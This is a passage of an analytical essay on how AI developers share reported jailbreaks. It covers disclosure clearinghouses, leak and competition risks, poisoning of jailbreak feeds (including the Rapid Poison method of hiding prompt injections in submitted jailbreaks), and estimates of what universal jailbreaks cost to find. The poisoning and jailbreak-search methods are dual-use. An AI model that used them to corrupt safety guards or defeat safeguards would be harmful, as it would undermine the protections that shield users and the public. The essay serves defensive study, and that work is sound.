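Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and limit nondisclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could then describe a jailbreak in general terms after a fix or a set period, and warn governments and other affected developers before then.

They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would check each reported jailbreak, grade it by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government agencies at once. Publication would wait until the developers had had reasonable time to fix the problem. The clearinghouse could also host shared datasets for training guards, pay bounties funded by the developers, and publish how long each model's fixes took. These statistics would fill part of the gap left by the Forum, though they would not cover the time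 before anyone reported the attack.

The idea builds on earlier work by some of the researchers who later developed FLARE-AI. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended that reports state how often a prompt produces the unwanted output, which makes it easier to rank flaws and see which ones transfer. Myers's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* describes the team's plans to try out a Disclosure Coordination Center.

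On July 1, 2026, researchers at several universities and other organizations released FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems. It turns one form, with six required fields, into a standardized report that software can process. It suggests developers and coordinating bodies the report might concern, and the reporter chooses who should receive it. Without the tool, notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). At launch, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations.

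One reporting channel leads to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists there review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build products on their models. The specialists can also issue public notices and the standard identifiers that security teams use to track vulnerabilities.

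Software flaws fit this process better than jailbreaks do. An identifier usually refers to a specific flaw in specific versions of a program, and a patch removes the flaw. A guard may block most versions of a jailbreak but not all, so CERT/CC would have to decide when to call the jailbreak fixed. Human review also adds to S. In the earlier example, if coordination took 25 days instead of two, the window would be 33 days, the same as without sharing.

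The US government has also created a clearinghouse, but for software vulnerabilities. A White House executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury and other departments to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with industry. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for these vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks. If someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to find a flaw in a bank's software, the clearinghouse's stated task covers the software flaw but not the weakness in the model's safeguards.

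The government launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July. It coordinates repairs but can't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the government hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first. Carnegie Mellon University sees FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible links to it. For now, no federal clearinghouse is responsible for passing jailbreaks from one AI company to another.

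Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, would rather improve existing channels than create new ones. He told a congressional subcommittee that building on trusted relationships is faster (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in this view. His approach is probably right for the Forum's six members, but it does little for a researcher whose emails go unanswered.

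### Leaks, privacy and competition law

A collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. But the recipients have to store them, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 6% with six recipients and 70% with 120.

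Companies could wait to share a jailbreak until they had fixed it in their own models, but this would leave other companies' models exposed for longer. They could also describe the trick without sharing a working prompt. This would give less help to less skilled attackers, but capable ones could rebuild the attack from the description, as Cisco's staff do from research papers. A small group with strict rules, like the Forum's, can exchange complete attacks more safely than an open group, which also has to watch for malicious contributions.

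Sharing can also expose users' private information. SAFE's draft would have members preserve evidence that includes prompts, records of what agents did, and credentials. A prompt injection found in someone's mailbox may come with the rest of their correspondence. Private information is easier to remove from jailbreaks, because a company can separate the trick from the user's request, as Piet and colleagues did for their detector, and share only the trick. Companies could also share generated variants, if someone checked that the model hadn't copied personal details into them. But investigators of an agent's failure may need the original records, and removing too much from them could hide the cause.

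Sharing raises competition law concerns because the companies that would benefit most are direct rivals. A regulator might object if a safety exchange also revealed a competitor's plans or unreleased capabilities. Sharing jailbreaks carries less of this risk than sharing information in the Forum's third category, capabilities of concern. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Meserole still asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they voluntarily give the government could become public. Legal uncertainty alone can slow sharing if lawyers have to approve each jailbreak before engineers can send it.

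### Free riding and those left outside

A company that pays for a jailbreak and shares it gives its competitors the benefit for free. Suppose a company pays a $24,000 bounty for a universal jailbreak that works on six companies' models. If the six split the bounty equally, each would pay $4,000. Without such an arrangement, each company might spend less on searching and wait for the others' discoveries. The jointly funded bounties that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would reduce this problem. 0DIN avoids it by charging for its feed, but companies that don't pay learn about the attacks later.

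A company may also like having a safer model than its competitors and see no reason to help them catch up. Longpre and colleagues suspect that such competitive incentives keep developers from passing on reports. But a company that fixes only its own model may do little to prevent the most serious misuse, because an attacker who needs help with a weapon can switch to another company's equally capable model. Sharing the jailbreak prevents more harm, but the company that shares it does the work while its competitor gets the safer product. Members of a small group can notice who never contributes and stop sharing with them. This is harder with 120 members, many of whom may have nothing to report.

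Neither group includes all the companies that need the information. The Forum does not include SpaceXAI or the French developer Mistral, while the Open Secure AI Alliance includes Mistral but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft belongs to both, but the Forum's rules limit what it can do with information it receives there. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with other leading AI companies, and its May brief still listed this as a plan. If the exchanges remain separate, each may miss most of the threats reported to the other, as happened with older threat feeds. Longpre and colleagues also expect large organizations to find it easier than small developers to connect their systems to standardized reports.

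People who run open-weight models are the hardest to reach, because developers can't update downloaded copies. In the *JailBound* tests, attacks also transferred more often to these models than to the commercial ones. A business that runs an open-weight model could add any detection rules SAFE eventually publishes to its own guard, but attackers could read the same rules and test new wordings against them.

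## Poisoning the feed

Poisoning means placing crafted material in a feed or training set so that the resulting defense malfunctions. Anyone who can report a jailbreak to an AI company can also report one designed to mislead the company. An attacker can also plant such a jailbreak without contacting the company, by using it and waiting for someone to notice. Either way, the company builds its next defense partly from text that an attacker wrote.

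A poisoner may want the defense to block harmless inputs. Suppose a bookshop retrains the guard on its chatbot using jailbreaks that customers report, and a crime novelist reports a dozen jailbreaks that all involve a rival author's detective. The guard may learn to treat the detective's name as a sign of a jailbreak and refuse every question about the rival's books.

Other attackers poison the feed so that the defense misses harmful inputs. A customer who wants to read endings might train the guard to associate gardening with innocent questions, then mention gardening in every jailbreak. The shop would probably discover the novelist's scheme sooner than this one, because customers complain about wrong refusals but not about getting an ending they asked for.

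### Worms that misled signature software

In the early 2000s, researchers built software that automatically wrote signatures for worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) showed in *Paragraph* how an attacker could mislead this software. One version of a system called Polygraph collected copies of a worm and wrote a signature that required every feature the copies shared. The attacker could put useless features in every copy, wait for a signature that required all of them, and then leave one out. The signature would miss the new copies until Polygraph caught one and corrected the signature, and then the attacker could leave out another.

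In a simulation with a million vulnerable computers, Polygraph normally needed five samples and stopped the worm after it had infected about 0.5% of the computers. When the worm carried 400 useless features, it infected 33%, even though the simulation assumed that corrected signatures reached every computer instantly. All the samples were correctly labeled, genuine copies of the worm, so confirming that each reported attack was real would not have helped.

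A second version of Polygraph worked more like a spam filter, weighting each feature by how much more often it appeared in worms than in normal traffic. It resisted this trick, but if a worm borrowed features from one kind of legitimate traffic, the software had to either block that traffic or miss the worm. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) derives limits on how quickly any software that extracts patterns in this way can find a correct signature when an adversary interferes.

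Defenders against worms could at least look for the bytes a worm must contain to exploit a given flaw, but a jailbreak may have no such fixed part.

### How antivirus companies copied false alarms

A false alarm can also spread from one company to others. VirusTotal scans files with many companies' antivirus engines and shares the files and verdicts with those companies. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, describes two demonstrations of the problem. In one, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, had Kaspersky add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

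In January 2010 Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 harmless files, adding false detections for ten of them. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged those ten files. Kaspersky blamed magazine tests that ran antivirus products on huge collections of unverified files. A product that didn't flag what the others flagged looked bad in such tests, so companies had a reason to copy each other's verdicts. Guard providers could face the same pressure if buyers compare them on unverified collections of jailbreaks.

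The antivirus company ESET, which had not flagged the files, thought the demonstration exaggerated the problem. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), several companies flagged only one or two of the files, and one company's online scanner called them merely suspicious. Kaspersky conceded that some of the detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, not copying. But in a joint Securelist post, *Cascading false positives*, researchers from ESET and Kaspersky agreed that false alarms do pass from one company to another.

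An accident from that spring supports them. Panda Security had published a harmless file for testing customers' connections to its cloud service, and its own servers deliberately flagged it. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* reports that on March 20 Kaspersky labeled the file as Bredolab, a real piece of malware. By mid-May about 20 more engines had flagged it, many of them also calling it Bredolab. Since the file had nothing to do with Bredolab, the engines that shared the name most likely copied it. Kaspersky had removed its detection by early June.

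False detections spread even when people had been told that a file was harmless. Boris Sharov, who headed Kaspersky's competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained what they were. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and half of the products did within a week.

### Deliberate false alarms and the accusation against Kaspersky

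In 2012 and 2013, an attacker used this weakness against antivirus companies by inserting malicious code into legitimate programs and submitting the altered copies through channels such as VirusTotal. The companies correctly classified the copies as malicious, but their software then also flagged the nearly identical originals.

Microsoft noticed the poisoning in March 2013, when customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed its antimalware research, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to find the cause. His team later found thousands of altered files. Batchelder said the whole industry had been vulnerable because its "systems were based on trust". AVG's former technology chief said bad samples came in waves, about four a year for four years.

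*Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals*, an August 2015 Reuters article, reported allegations by two unnamed former employees of Kaspersky Lab. They said the company had for more than ten years secretly tricked competitors' products into flagging harmless files, and that its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his software.

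Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and said its 2010 demonstration was a one-time experiment that it had made public. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) called the accusation "complete nonsense" and said his company had been a victim too: in November 2012, its products blocked the Steam gaming client and programs from Mail.ru and QQ after the company had received altered copies of them for months. In a second statement in August 2015, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that emails Reuters had obtained might not be genuine.

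The public evidence doesn't show who was responsible. The accusation rests largely on anonymous sources, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. But the attacks are not in doubt, since Microsoft, AVG, Avast and Kaspersky all described them.

### Rapid Poison

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could poison Rapid Response, the method that trains a guard on machine-written variants of observed jailbreaks. Huang is affiliated with Anthropic, which uses this method. Before publishing, the team informed the parties it thought the findings might affect.

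In the experiment, the attacker can only submit jailbreaks and cannot alter the harmless training data or the labels. Another language model checks each submission and accepts it only if it looks harmful and pursues the same goal as the original jailbreak.

The attacker hides instructions for the model that writes the variants inside the submission. This is an indirect prompt injection against the defender. The model produces harmless text that suits the attacker instead of variants, and the pipeline labels that text as a jailbreak. The instructions have no effect during the check, so the submission still looks like an ordinary jailbreak.

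Google's Gemini models wrote the variants. The guard, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 6,000 samples, half of them variants and half harmless queries from WildChat.

### How a few submissions become many samples

The defender had R = 300 jailbreaks for each of three strategies and generated S = 1,000 variants per strategy. Each submission therefore produced S/R, or about 3.3, training samples. An attacker who submits r jailbreaks controls about

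r × S/R

samples. With r = 18 this is 60, or 1% of the 6,000. The 18 submissions made up 6% of the jailbreaks for one strategy and 2% of all the jailbreaks. The 1% is an upper bound, because the hidden instructions sometimes fail. If they worked half the time, the attacker would control only about 30 samples.

Huang and colleagues also write that a single submission can expand into hundreds of samples. That would be true of a defender with fewer examples, though it wasn't true of their own experiment. The next table still uses 1,000 variants per strategy and is based on the assumption that the hidden instructions always work.

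| Jailbreaks per strategy | Samples from each | Submissions needed to control 60 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3 | 18 |
| 30 | 33 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

In the last row, a single poisoned submission would supply a sixth of the training data. Rapid Response is fast because it learns from one example, but this also gives whoever wrote that example the most influence.

### What the poisoned guards did

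With 1% of the samples poisoned, the guard blocked every harmless prompt in the format the attacker targeted, whether that was multiple-choice questions or JSON, a common data format. Without poisoning, it blocked almost none. Attacks on school and university subjects worked less consistently. The guard blocked 98% of professional law questions when the attacker targeted that subject, but only 47% of high school biology questions when the attacker targeted biology. Across the five subjects tested, it blocked an average of 78% of questions on the target subject and 5% of those on other subjects.

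An attacker could also target a company's product. One poisoned guard blocked 98% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT, but only 19% of those that mentioned Claude.

The results for ordinary queries in general are less clear. The paper's summary reports a false positive rate of up to 88% with 1% of the data poisoned, while the detailed results show 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned. Either would make a guard unusable, but a defender would notice the problem almost immediately.

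Huang and colleagues trained the guard to associate an innocuous theme with safety so that it would miss harmful requests. When a plainly harmful request included the theme, the guard missed it up to 96% of the time. It also missed many jailbreaks of kinds it had just been trained to block. In one test, a theme from popular fiction got 55% of PAIR jailbreaks past the poisoned guard and none past a clean one. For another theme, adding random text of the same length didn't make the guard classify harmful requests as safe, so the effect came from the theme and not just from the longer prompt.

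The attacks that caused false positives depended on the hidden instructions. When the researchers tried to make the guard block product names without these instructions, it blocked fewer than 10% of the targeted queries. The attack that caused missed jailbreaks also worked on a second, much smaller guard. It worked even when the researchers put the poisoned samples straight into the training data, so protecting the model that writes the variants isn't enough if an attacker has another way into the training set.

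### What the experiment leaves out

Huang and colleagues attacked a reconstruction of Rapid Response, not a company's production system. No one read the submissions or the generated samples, and nothing limited how many jailbreaks one contributor could supply. They evaluated the guard directly after training, without first testing it on varied harmless traffic or running it in a shadow deployment. A company that did either would be unlikely to release a guard that blocked all JSON, because programmers use JSON constantly.

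The pipeline also doesn't appear to have checked whether the generated samples were jailbreaks. Many variants in the original benchmark also failed to make a harmful request, so a defender used to such failures might not recognize sabotage.

Sangfor has a person confirm each threat and also checks the labels, which would probably have stopped this attack. Ming and colleagues write that they keep the confirmation step because it makes the system "hard to poison". By contrast, *GuardrailAgent* describes a defense that updates itself from published datasets and papers "without human intervention", so someone who publishes a poisoned dataset might get its contents directly into the defense's store.

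### Checking submissions and samples

Huang and colleagues tested two defenses. In the first, a small Gemini model checked every submission for hidden instructions. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. On average, only about two of the attacker's 18 submissions would get through. To get 18 through, the attacker would have to send about 175, which a defender should notice more easily. The defender would also lose about 11 of every 300 genuine jailbreaks, which is a modest loss.

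The researchers also tried to remove the hidden instructions and keep the rest of each submission. This worked badly because the cleaning often deleted the whole submission or left traces of the instructions. Discarding suspicious submissions seems safer.

The second defense replaced the model that wrote the variants with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The false positive rate on professional law fell from 98% to zero. However, the researchers tested only this target, using fixed instructions they hadn't adapted to the new model. They point out that other researchers' adaptive attacks have beaten both this model and several detectors.

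They discuss checking the generated samples but did not test this. They worry that a strict filter would also remove unusual variants, which help the guard generalize. Even so, the check looks promising, because the poisoned samples were harmless texts labeled as jailbreaks. These samples made up 2% of the 3,000 generated. A person who read 150 at random would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and at a minute each this would take two and a half hours. A language model could check all 3,000, though *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that guards used to screen training data for AI agents let through enough poisoned samples to compromise the agent.

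Limiting how many jailbreaks the company accepts from each person would make the attack take more work. With a limit of three per update, the attacker would need six identities. This would be a serious obstacle in a bounty program that vets its members, but a small one if the company collects jailbreaks from anonymous accounts. Limits also discard honest work, since a few skilled hackers may supply many of the best reports.

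Records of where each sample came from help with cleanup after poisoning. Sangfor retrains its guard from the original base model each time, so going back to an earlier version removes the effects of a bad update. But it also reuses data from earlier updates, so an unnoticed poisoned sample would affect every later version until someone traced and deleted it. Strictly requiring these records, however, makes it harder to accept anonymous reports.

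Antivirus companies could also recognize harmless files by their source. In 2015 VirusTotal (2015) began collecting lists of legitimate files from large software developers, and marked those files when it passed them on. In the first week, with Microsoft's files alone, this corrected more than 6,000 false alarms. Sharov cautioned that no company can collect every harmless file. A list of harmless prompts would be far less complete.

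### What release tests would catch

Testing the guard on harmless traffic it hasn't trained on reveals broad damage but can miss a narrow attack. Suppose the attacker targets a subject that appears in one of every 10,000 harmless queries, and the guard normally blocks 0.1% of harmless queries by mistake. A test with 10,000 queries would contain about one on that subject. A poisoned guard that blocked it would make about 11 mistakes instead of 10, a difference nobody would notice. Sangfor's release rule has a similar gap. It requires a score of at least 95 on the new threat and allows a drop of up to five points on any earlier one, so damage to a harmless subject outside those tests wouldn't stop a release.

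Shadow deployment would work better here because it covers much more traffic. With a million harmless queries a day, about 100 would concern the targeted subject. The new guard would flag nearly all of them, while the old one would let them through. Staff who grouped these disagreements by subject could find the pattern within a day if they were allowed to read the queries.

Neither test is likely to expose a guard that has learned to miss harmful requests containing a particular theme, because the guard behaves normally until an attacker uses the theme, and the defender doesn't know which theme to test. The best chance to stop this attack is therefore before training, while the poisoned samples are still visible in the data.

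### What checking costs in time

Each of these checks lengthens the exposure to genuine attacks. In the earlier model, with a new threat every four days, adding a one-day shadow deployment to Sangfor's 16-hour update raises the share of time with at least one threat open from 15% to 34%. If each threat first goes unnoticed for a week, the same extra day raises the share only from 85% to 89%. Skipping the checks therefore reduces exposure only slightly for a defender who is slow to notice attacks.

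Huang and colleagues show that a pipeline with neither human review nor a check on the generated samples is unsafe, and that it is fast partly because it omits them. They also argue that a system like Rapid Response can't combine fast adaptation, good generalization and resistance to poisoning, but their experiments don't establish this. Replacing a single model stopped one of their attacks completely, and they didn't test either safeguard.

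A defender can reduce the conflict by releasing a human-written signature first, as Cisco can, while the retrained guard goes through the full checks. Hidden instructions aimed at a language model won't affect a person writing a signature, though useless features in the jailbreak could still make the signature too narrow.

### One error, many subscribers

Agreement between antivirus companies is good evidence that a file is malicious only if they reached their verdicts independently. If four companies each have a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a given harmless file, the chance that all four flag it is one in 100 million when their errors are independent, but one in 100 when three of them copy the fourth. ESET's researchers mention a test that accepted a file as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it, so copied errors could have led the organizers to accept a harmless file.

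Subscribers to a jailbreak feed would have the same problem if they treated its entries as confirmed. A shared rule that blocks harmless legal questions would block them at every company that installs it. If the feed distributes original jailbreaks instead of rules, each company generates its own variants, and a company whose model ignores the instructions hidden in a poisoned submission might avoid the problem. But every company would still receive that submission, and those that use the same model to write variants would probably all fail.

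The antivirus companies reduced the problem by trusting each other less. AVG said the bad samples stopped after it installed special filters and improved its detection engine, and security executives told Reuters in 2015 that companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without question. Independent checks use up only a small part of the time that sharing saves. In the earlier example of six companies, an extra day of checking at each would lengthen the average exposure window from 10 days to 11, compared with 33 without sharing.

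## What a new jailbreak costs an attacker

An update that blocks a jailbreak achieves little if the attacker can quickly and cheaply find another. Suppose an attacker pays C for each new jailbreak, and the defender blocks it W days after its first use. If the attacker always has the next one ready, access to the model costs

C/W

per day. A $60 jailbreak that lasts two days gives access for $30 a day. The defender can double this price by blocking attacks twice as fast or by making new ones twice as expensive to find. But when jailbreaks are this cheap, speed alone won't keep determined attackers out. Even if the defender blocked every jailbreak within an hour, uninterrupted access would cost $1,440 a day, which many criminal groups could afford.

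### Putting a price on jailbreaks

The nonprofit FAR.AI estimated C for leading models in July 2026. Its researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Twenty-three of them can carry a harmful request on their own. The others strengthen the request, change its form or follow up on the model's answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

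The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. It used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain. If at least four succeeded, the team tried 24 others, and if at least half of those succeeded, it tried all 72. The team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72.

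| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists | 0 |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. People checked 600 responses and found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. Scattered false successes are very unlikely to produce a universal jailbreak, which needs 54 successes out of 72.

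The average cost is what the team spent on using the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the team found. The figures imply that testing a random combination cost about $3.70 on Grok and $5 on Gemini. So Grok was cheaper to break mainly because attacks worked on it more often.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 may be near-copies of each other. The team therefore also estimated what it would cost to find the first one, which is roughly

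price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried,

with an adjustment for working candidates that closely resemble each other. Most of the saving comes from discarding bad candidates early. Suppose one candidate in 100 works, and the attacker needs 103 attempts to be confident that a candidate is universal. Testing every candidate fully would take 10,300 attempts. If the attacker first tries each one eight times and only a tenth of them pass, the average falls to 17.5 attempts per candidate, or 1,750 in total.

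By this method, the first universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models.

These prices leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit and of replacing accounts that the provider bans. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts.

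Attackers can switch to another company's model, so the cost of a new jailbreak to them is the cost for whichever capable model is cheapest to jailbreak. Outside biology, that model was Grok 4.5.

### Why a feed can't block attacks one at a time

About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5. If the same share of all 100 million combinations works, there are more than six million working attacks. A feed that listed one per minute would take about twelve years to list them all.

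The bookshop has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a customer can choose from ten characters, ten settings and ten literary forms, they have 1,000 ways to ask for a novel's ending. Blocking one exact combination leaves 999. A guard that recognizes the librarian in any setting and form blocks 100, and a guard that recognizes any character revealing an ending blocks all 1,000.

FAR.AI usually took the idea behind a published prompt and wrote a new version, because it expected providers to have blocked the well-known prompts. An attack feed should therefore list the techniques an attack combines, since the attack's exact wording will soon be out of date.

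Defenders could start with the small set of effective techniques the red-teamer relied on, some of which raised the success rate on both vulnerable models and in every domain. Techniques chosen by the expert also worked best in the same places as those chosen at random, so a company could find many of its weak points with a low-effort random search. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each newly found jailbreak into a reusable template and testing it in combination with others. A defender could extend proliferation similarly by asking for variants that mix the new technique with known ones instead of only rewording the example.

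The price of finding a universal jailbreak is inversely proportional to the number of combinations that still work, so it stays low until the defender has blocked nearly all of them. If SpaceXAI blocked 90% of the combinations that work on Grok 4.5, the price would rise from $58 to about $580. To raise it to $14,000, SpaceXAI would have to block about 99.6%.

Progress in one domain doesn't guarantee progress in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many or more than Grok 4.3.

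### What "none found" shows

A search of 1,000 random combinations can miss the ones that work if they are rare. If 0.3% of all combinations worked on Claude Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 5% of the time. FAR.AI's result is therefore compatible with as many as 300,000 working combinations among the 100 million.

The same calculation gives the $14,000 figure, a lower estimate of the average cost for an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's toolkit. A lucky attacker, or one with a better search method, could pay much less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore calls the test "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

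FAR.AI also left out attacks that use the target's responses to improve, because running them against every request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The result still shows that an attacker can't break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol just by trying a collection of well-known techniques, which was enough to break the other two models.

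### A contest in which both sides adapt

The closest thing to a public experiment in which attacker and defender both adapted took place before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, attacked the model's safeguards and reported what worked. OpenAI then improved the safeguards, and AISI attacked again.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

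AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. An ordinary attacker lacks these advantages and would probably need longer to find a jailbreak, though nobody has published how much longer.

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after launch and found no universal jailbreak. The two results don't conflict, since OpenAI had just fixed the reported attacks and FAR.AI didn't adapt its attacks. On August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave named GPT-5.6 Sol as the most recent model with a known universal jailbreak, which had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks. They may mean one of the jailbreaks AISI found before launch, so their statement is weak evidence that someone also broke the released version.

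The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

At an assumed $300 an hour, six hours of one specialist's time would cost $1,800, about an eighth of FAR.AI's lower estimate for random search on the best-defended models. The comparison is rough, because AISI's staff bring years of experience and more than one person may have worked on the attack. But it suggests that an expert can find a jailbreak for much less than random search would cost.

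OpenAI doesn't report how many hours AISI needed in each round, so outsiders can't tell whether the fixes made the next jailbreak harder to find. The fixes clearly didn't stop a skilled team with inside information from finding one. Cybersecurity may also be a harder domain to defend than biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations but only 80.6% of cybersecurity ones.

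Over a longer period, the work needed to find a jailbreak does seem to have increased. Timm and colleagues consider the best current safeguards much more robust than their predecessors and credit more than a year of work on layered defenses. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing models with their developers, Davies adds that attacks become more sophisticated as defenses improve. However, AISI needed only hours to find a jailbreak for each of the two OpenAI models, so those results don't show a clear increase.

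### Fixed defenses and moving ones

The best-known evidence against jailbreak and prompt injection defenses is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). In it, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

Defenders of continuous updating can reply that none of the 12 defenses changed during the attack. A provider that noticed the search could have blocked it or suspended the account before the attacker succeeded. Nasr and colleagues also did not try to limit the attacker's costs. They assumed ample computing power, and in the tests of detectors their search program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. They state that they wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken, not how hard it was.

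The reply has a weakness because it assumes the defender notices the search and can respond before it ends. AISI's six hours are less than half of the roughly 16 hours Sangfor needs to update its guard after someone starts confirming a threat. An attacker who can download a copy of the guard can also search in private, so the defender sees only the finished attack.

Nasr and colleagues' results also count against training a guard only on old attacks. They write that in computer vision, training gave meaningful robustness only when it kept searching for new attacks as the model learned, and that it protected only against the types of attack in that search. This favors OpenAI's automated attacker over a feed, provided the automated attacker tries the kinds of attack that people will use.

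### Jailbreaks of late 2026 models

More recent figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
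| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and in 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between OpenAI's and Google's models is much smaller in Gray Swan's test than in FAR.AI's, but Gray Swan counts any success, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most requests in a domain.

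In a contest from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, or about once in 36 messages. The safeguards of the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed about once in 330 messages, and those of the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, about once in nine. Nearly three quarters of the participants never succeeded. The other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each, so a provider faces a small number of skilled people who can break safeguards repeatedly.

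In a long project, whether an attacker can repeat a successful jailbreak matters more than the effort needed to find it. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to require dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needed a separate jailbreak, the attacker's effort would increase exponentially. This is true if one failure ends the project, for example because OpenAI bans the account. With 50 steps and a 90% chance of success at each, the attacker would finish only about one project in 194. But an attacker who can retry failed steps needs about 56 attempts on average, and the effort grows in proportion to the number of steps. OpenAI's argument therefore depends heavily on account bans.

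### Automated search against automated patching

Companies can also run automated searches for jailbreaks before attackers find them. OpenAI used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data center chip, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million.

OpenAI tested the best attack from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack hardly reduced its ability. The attacker could solve 10.0% of the tasks with the original safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

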